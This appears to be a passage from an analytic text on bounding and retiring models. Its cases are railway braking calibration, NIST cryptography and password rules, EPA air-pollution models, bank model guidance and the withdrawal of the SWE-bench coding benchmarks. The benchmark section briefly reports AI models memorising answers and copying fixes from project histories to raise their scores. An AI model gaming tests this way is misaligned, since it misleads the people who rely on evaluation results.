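| Assumption 2 | Sellers make few attempts. Signpost: linked accounts upload more than 50 near-identical pictures in a day. |
| Performance indicator | Each month, staff inspect 5,000 published listings chosen at random. Threshold: ten or more show an illegal weapon. |
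| Responsible person | The head of marketplace safety checks the signposts weekly and the indicator monthly. |
| Action | If a signpost appears or the indicator crosses its threshold, staff review every new listing in the affected categories until new tests are complete. |
| Next full review | In six months, or before any change to the classifier. |

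## How a model can be bounded or retired

Once an organisation knows where a model stops being reliable, it can bound the model or retire it. Bounding means keeping the model but limiting its uses or adding something to compensate for its error. Retiring means withdrawing the model from new assessments and choosing what to do about existing decisions based on it.

### A margin, a limit and an error term

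Suppose a railway calculates stopping distances by assuming that its trains always slow down by 1 metre per second every second. A train at v metres per second then needs v²/2 metres to stop. Real brakes heat up and grip less at high speed, so three test runs give longer stopping distances than the formula does.

| Speed (m/s) | Calculated (m) | Measured (m) | Difference (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 210 | 10 |
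| 30 | 450 | 480 | 30 |
| 40 | 800 | 870 | 70 |

The railway could add a margin of 10% to every calculated distance, which would cover all three tests. Appendix K builds in a margin for reactors by prescribing pessimistic assumptions. But the shortfall grows from 5% of the calculated distance at 20 m/s to almost 9% at 40 m/s, so 10% may be too little for a faster train. The railway could also restrict the model to speeds of up to 40 m/s. That is safer, but an engineer planning a service at 60 m/s couldn't use the model.

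In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed estimating the model's error along with everything else. They write an observation z under conditions x as

z(x) = ρ η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε.

Here η is the model's output, θ is the set of adjustable settings, such as the braking rate, ρ is a scale factor, and ε is measurement noise. The discrepancy δ(x) is the part of the gap that comes from the model being wrong. As *Uncertainty Quantification in Case of Imperfect Models* (2020) explains, Kennedy and O'Hagan describe δ with a Gaussian process. The analyst specifies how large the discrepancy tends to be and how closely its values match under similar conditions, then estimates δ from the data.

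For the trains, suppose ρ is 1 and the discrepancy has a mean of zero before any tests, with a standard deviation of 50 metres. Suppose also that its correlation between two speeds that differ by d is exp(−d²/200), and that the noise has a standard deviation of 5 metres. At 35 m/s, between two of the tests, the method adds 53 metres to the calculated distance, with a standard deviation of 8. At 60 m/s it adds only 11 metres, with a standard deviation of 49, although the gap widened with speed in the tests. The nearest test is 20 m/s away and has little influence, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the analyst's initial assumptions.

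Another analyst might draw a parabola through the same three differences. The parabola gives 47.5 metres at 35 m/s, close to the first answer, but 210 metres at 60 m/s. If the parabola is right, a train at 60 m/s needs 2,010 metres to stop, and the first analyst's estimate plus two standard deviations is 100 metres too short. The three tests aren't enough to show which analyst is right, so the railway needs tests at higher speeds or a better theory of how brakes heat up.

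The method also cannot reliably separate a wrong setting from a wrong model. If the brakes really deliver about 0.95 m/s², the calculated distances rise by 5% and the discrepancies shrink to 0, 7.5 and 30 metres, which fits the tests equally well. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) calls this an identifiability problem, in which the observations do not determine a unique value for the setting. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) warns that the fitted settings depend on the analyst's assumptions about the discrepancy, and that users should not expect them to have a physical meaning. A railway that replaced its brakes because of the fitted rate might be repairing the wrong thing. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) describes the method as unstable for estimating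 settings but more robust for prediction.

A smooth discrepancy term is of little use against an attacker. The faulty processor in *Bug Attacks* multiplies every pair of numbers correctly except one, so tests on neighbouring pairs would suggest that the pair the attacker would use needs no correction.

### Statuses and dates for cryptography

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a document that gives each cryptographic algorithm a status. Each status reflects a judgement about what attackers can do, for instance that nobody can find two files with the same hash.

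| Status | What a user may do |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | Use the algorithm, following NIST's guidance |
| Deprecated | Use it, but accept some risk |
| Legacy use | Process data that someone has already protected with it, such as an old signature |
| Disallowed | Not use it for the stated purpose |

NIST assigns an algorithm a status for a particular purpose. According to the IBM Crypto Education Community (2025), the latest draft prohibits using the signature algorithm DSA to create new signatures but allows using it to verify existing ones.

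The phase-out of SHA-1, a hash function from the 1990s, has been under way for two decades. In slides for a 2015 conference, Roginsky and Vassilev (2015) of NIST date the first transition plans to 2005 and list attacks on SHA-1 among the reasons for them. The attacks let someone prepare two documents with the same hash, get a signature on the harmless one and attach it to the other. NIST stopped allowing SHA-1 for most new signatures after 2013, but people may still check old ones. This legacy use is defensible because the forger has to prepare both documents before anyone signs. A signature from before the attacks is therefore still good evidence, provided the verifier has some proof of its date.

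*Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024) proposed a schedule for retiring SHA-1 completely by the end of 2030. That edition was still a draft in August 2026, when Encryption Consulting listed the March 2019 edition as the latest final version.

A large quantum computer could work out the private keys of RSA and elliptic-curve methods. Nobody has built such a computer, but NIST has drafted a plan to deprecate these methods by 2030 and phase them out by 2035, according to AppViewX's *A Closer Look at NIST’s Deadlines to Deprecate Legacy Encryption Algorithms*.

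Legacy use is much harder to defend here than for SHA-1. Someone who has worked out a private key can sign anything and backdate it, so a verifier would need independent proof of when the signature was made. Encrypted data are at greater risk, because an attacker can record a message now and decrypt it once a quantum computer can break the encryption. If a hospital encrypts a file with RSA in 2034 and the file has to stay secret for 30 years, a ban in 2035 comes too late to protect it. It therefore makes sense to move long-lived secrets to the new methods first, well before the deadline.

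### How NIST withdrew its password rules

In 2004 NIST published a way to estimate how hard a password is to guess. The first character counted for 4 bits of entropy, the next seven for 2 bits each, and later ones for less. A site that required capitals and characters other than letters could add 6 bits. An eight-character password under such a rule scored 4 + 14 + 6 = 24 bits, as if users chose at random from about 17 million (2²⁴) passwords. At its lowest security level, NIST allowed an attacker a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so the site could permit 16,384 guesses.

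People who have to add a capital letter and a digit to a password tend to choose something like "Password1", which attackers try early. In 2010, Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues ran then-current cracking techniques against real passwords from several websites, the largest collection having more than 32 million. *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies* concluded that NIST's entropy figure was not a valid measure of the security a password policy provides.

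NIST's method gives a six-character password 14 bits of entropy, which implies that one guess has a 1 in 16,384 chance of being right. In the 2009 leak of 32 million passwords from the gaming website RockYou, the security company Imperva counted 290,731 accounts that used "123456", or about one in 110. An attacker who tried only that password on each account would have succeeded about 150 times as often as the estimate implied.

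Better data would not have fixed average entropy as a measure of password strength. Suppose half of a site's users choose the same password and the other half choose at random from 2⁶⁰ possibilities. The average entropy is 31 bits, which suggests about two billion guesses, but one guess opens half the accounts. *Science of guessing* called for researchers to stop using this kind of entropy to measure passwords. In a study of 12,000 passwords, Kelley and colleagues (2012) found that requiring long passwords, with no other restrictions, gave excellent resistance to guessing compared with the other policies they tested.

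NIST began to advise against the old rules in 2017 and prohibited them in July 2025. Under its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), a site must not require mixtures of character types or periodic password changes, but it must force a change if there is evidence that the password has been compromised. A password that is the only protection needs at least 15 characters, and the site must check it against a list of common and stolen passwords and limit failed attempts. These requirements address what attackers actually do, but they cover only guessing. NIST notes that passwords do not resist phishing, in which the attacker tricks the user into typing the password on a false page.

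In *Password policies of most top websites fail to follow best practices* (2022), Kevin Lee, Sten Sjöberg and Arvind Narayanan found that 45% of 120 of the most popular English-language websites still required particular types of character, and 75% failed to block the most common passwords. NIST had not yet prohibited character requirements, but it had been discouraging them for five years. Its guidelines bind federal agencies, not private companies, and other organisations had written character requirements into their own standards. The payment card industry's 2022 standard, for example, still requires both letters and digits.

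### Replacing an air-pollution model

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was able to plan a replacement in more detail because it decides which models companies may use in permit applications. A company that wants to build a factory has to predict how much its chimneys will add to pollution at ground level. Companies used a model called ISC3 for this until the agency adopted AERMOD, which describes the lowest layer of the atmosphere more realistically. EPA (2000) proposed the change five years before the final rule, EPA's *Revision to the Guideline on Air Quality Models* (2005). Public comments caused part of the delay. Nearly every commenter wanted AERMOD to include downwash, the effect of a building that drags smoke down to the ground, so that nobody would have to run two models for one chimney.

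EPA first compared the predictions of ISC3 and AERMOD with measured pollution. In 19 of 20 cases, an early version of AERMOD predicted the highest concentration at least as well as ISC3. In the most extreme case, ISC3's prediction was about nine times too high and AERMOD's was about right.

The agency then ran both models on 96 combinations of chimney, building and terrain to show users how their results would change. On flat or gently sloping ground without downwash, AERMOD's predictions averaged 0.96 times ISC3's. In the downwash cases they averaged 0.82 times ISC3's, but individual ratios ranged from 0.08 to 3.67. At the highest ratio, a factory that ISC3 put at half the legal limit would be at 1.8 times the limit under AERMOD.

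When EPA replaced the air quality model ISC3 with AERMOD, companies could use either model for one year. After that they were supposed to use AERMOD, though authorities could still accept an ISC3 analysis if they had already approved the plan for it. Some commenters called a year too short, and EPA replied that AERMOD had been publicly available for several years. The agency also kept a simpler screening model, SCREEN3, until its successor was ready, because it considered SCREEN3 conservative enough. Lakes Environmental's *U.S. EPA’s Guideline on Air Quality Models Published* reports another one-year transition for changes to AERMOD in November 2024. EPA allowed three years when AERMOD replaced CALINE3, a model of pollution from road traffic.

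EPA expected AERMOD to reveal violations that ISC3 had missed. If a company applying for a permit finds that existing plants nearby already break a limit, it can still get the permit as long as its own contribution at that place and time is insignificant. If the contribution is significant, the company must first reduce or offset it. Either way, the state must deal with the violation "within a timely manner". This is fair to the new applicant, but an old plant may not be checked until someone wants to build nearby.

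### Bank models

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, how much capital to hold and which payments look like money laundering. American bank regulators recently retired their rules for managing such models. From 2011 the main guidance was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7, which told banks to keep an inventory of their models, including recently retired ones, and to have each model tested by people who had not built it.

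On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that letter, and two other bank regulators issued the same text. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists what else the regulators withdrew, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on money-laundering models. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, which should match their effort to the risk. According to Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026), it sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face criticism merely for departing from it. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, supervisors can still object when poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

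The regulators' replacement guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. The 2011 letter had no such exception. The regulators plan to ask for information about these systems, but for now a bank that uses a chatbot to summarise loan applications has lost the old guidance and has no specific guidance to replace it.

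### Two coding tests withdrawn in five months

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. A model gets a description of a bug and has to fix the code, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 after engineers had removed unsuitable problems from an older collection. Developers widely reported scores on it, and OpenAI considers tracking such abilities an important part of its Preparedness Framework.

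OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). One hidden test, for instance, required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. If those 82 problems were impossible, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

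The audit also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem, and all three reproduced some original repairs or problem texts. Memorised answers raise a model's score, while tests that reject correct repairs lower it. A score that is too low is the dangerous error for anyone arguing that a system is too weak to cause harm. Nobody knows how much the two errors cancel for a given model.

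OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead of SWE-bench Verified. It had found fewer memorised answers in Pro, but had not yet audited Pro's tasks as it had Verified's. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported such an audit and retracted the advice. Of the 731 public tasks, AI agents and a researcher judged 200 to be broken, and software engineers judged 249 to be. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By the lower count, 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so at least 7.7 percentage points of the best score must have come from broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests that incomplete repairs could pass.

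Others had also found problems with SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an audit of the whole set, which judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The maintainers were told but did not reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied answers from the projects' histories.

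Nobody has the authority to withdraw such a benchmark for everyone. Before the retraction, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had put SWE-Bench Pro scores on a public dashboard. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how CAIS checked its set-up by reproducing published results for GPT-5.4, which shows that the scores are repeatable but not that the tasks are sound. In September, Epoch AI still had a page for SWE-bench Verified, with the rating "Flawed".

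### The steps of a retirement

These cases suggest five steps for withdrawing a model, and most of them also show what happens when somebody leaves one out.

1. List what depends on the model. The list should include contracts, other organisations' standards and software, as well as the owner's own decisions. Without it, copies of the model survive its withdrawal, as the password rules did.
2. Run the old and new models in parallel on the same cases. EPA did this before it adopted AERMOD. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro without giving it the same audit as Verified, and had to withdraw the recommendation five months later.
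3. Set a date, and name a replacement. The military failure-rate handbook had neither when its updates stopped, so engineers kept using it, and the EU's AI Act sets no date for revising its compute threshold. A date for a threat model also needs an emergency clause, because attackers will not wait for 2035 if someone builds a large quantum computer in 2029.
4. Define legacy use. If NIST banned SHA-1 for every purpose, a court could not check the signature on a contract from 2008. If it allowed SHA-1 for anything that users called "legacy", they could go on signing new contracts with it.
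5. Recheck past decisions. The old model may have approved something that its successor would reject. OpenAI acknowledged that faulty tests can misrepresent safety cases, but neither of its announcements names a past decision that it reopened.

Rechecking is the most expensive step, but the parallel run can show which factories to recheck first. In EPA's 20 downwash cases, AERMOD's prediction was at most 3.67 times that of ISC3. A factory that ISC3 put below 27% of the legal limit would probably pass under AERMOD too, so a state could start with the factories above that level. The ratio could be higher outside those 20 cases, so the state should also test a random sample of the factories below 27%.
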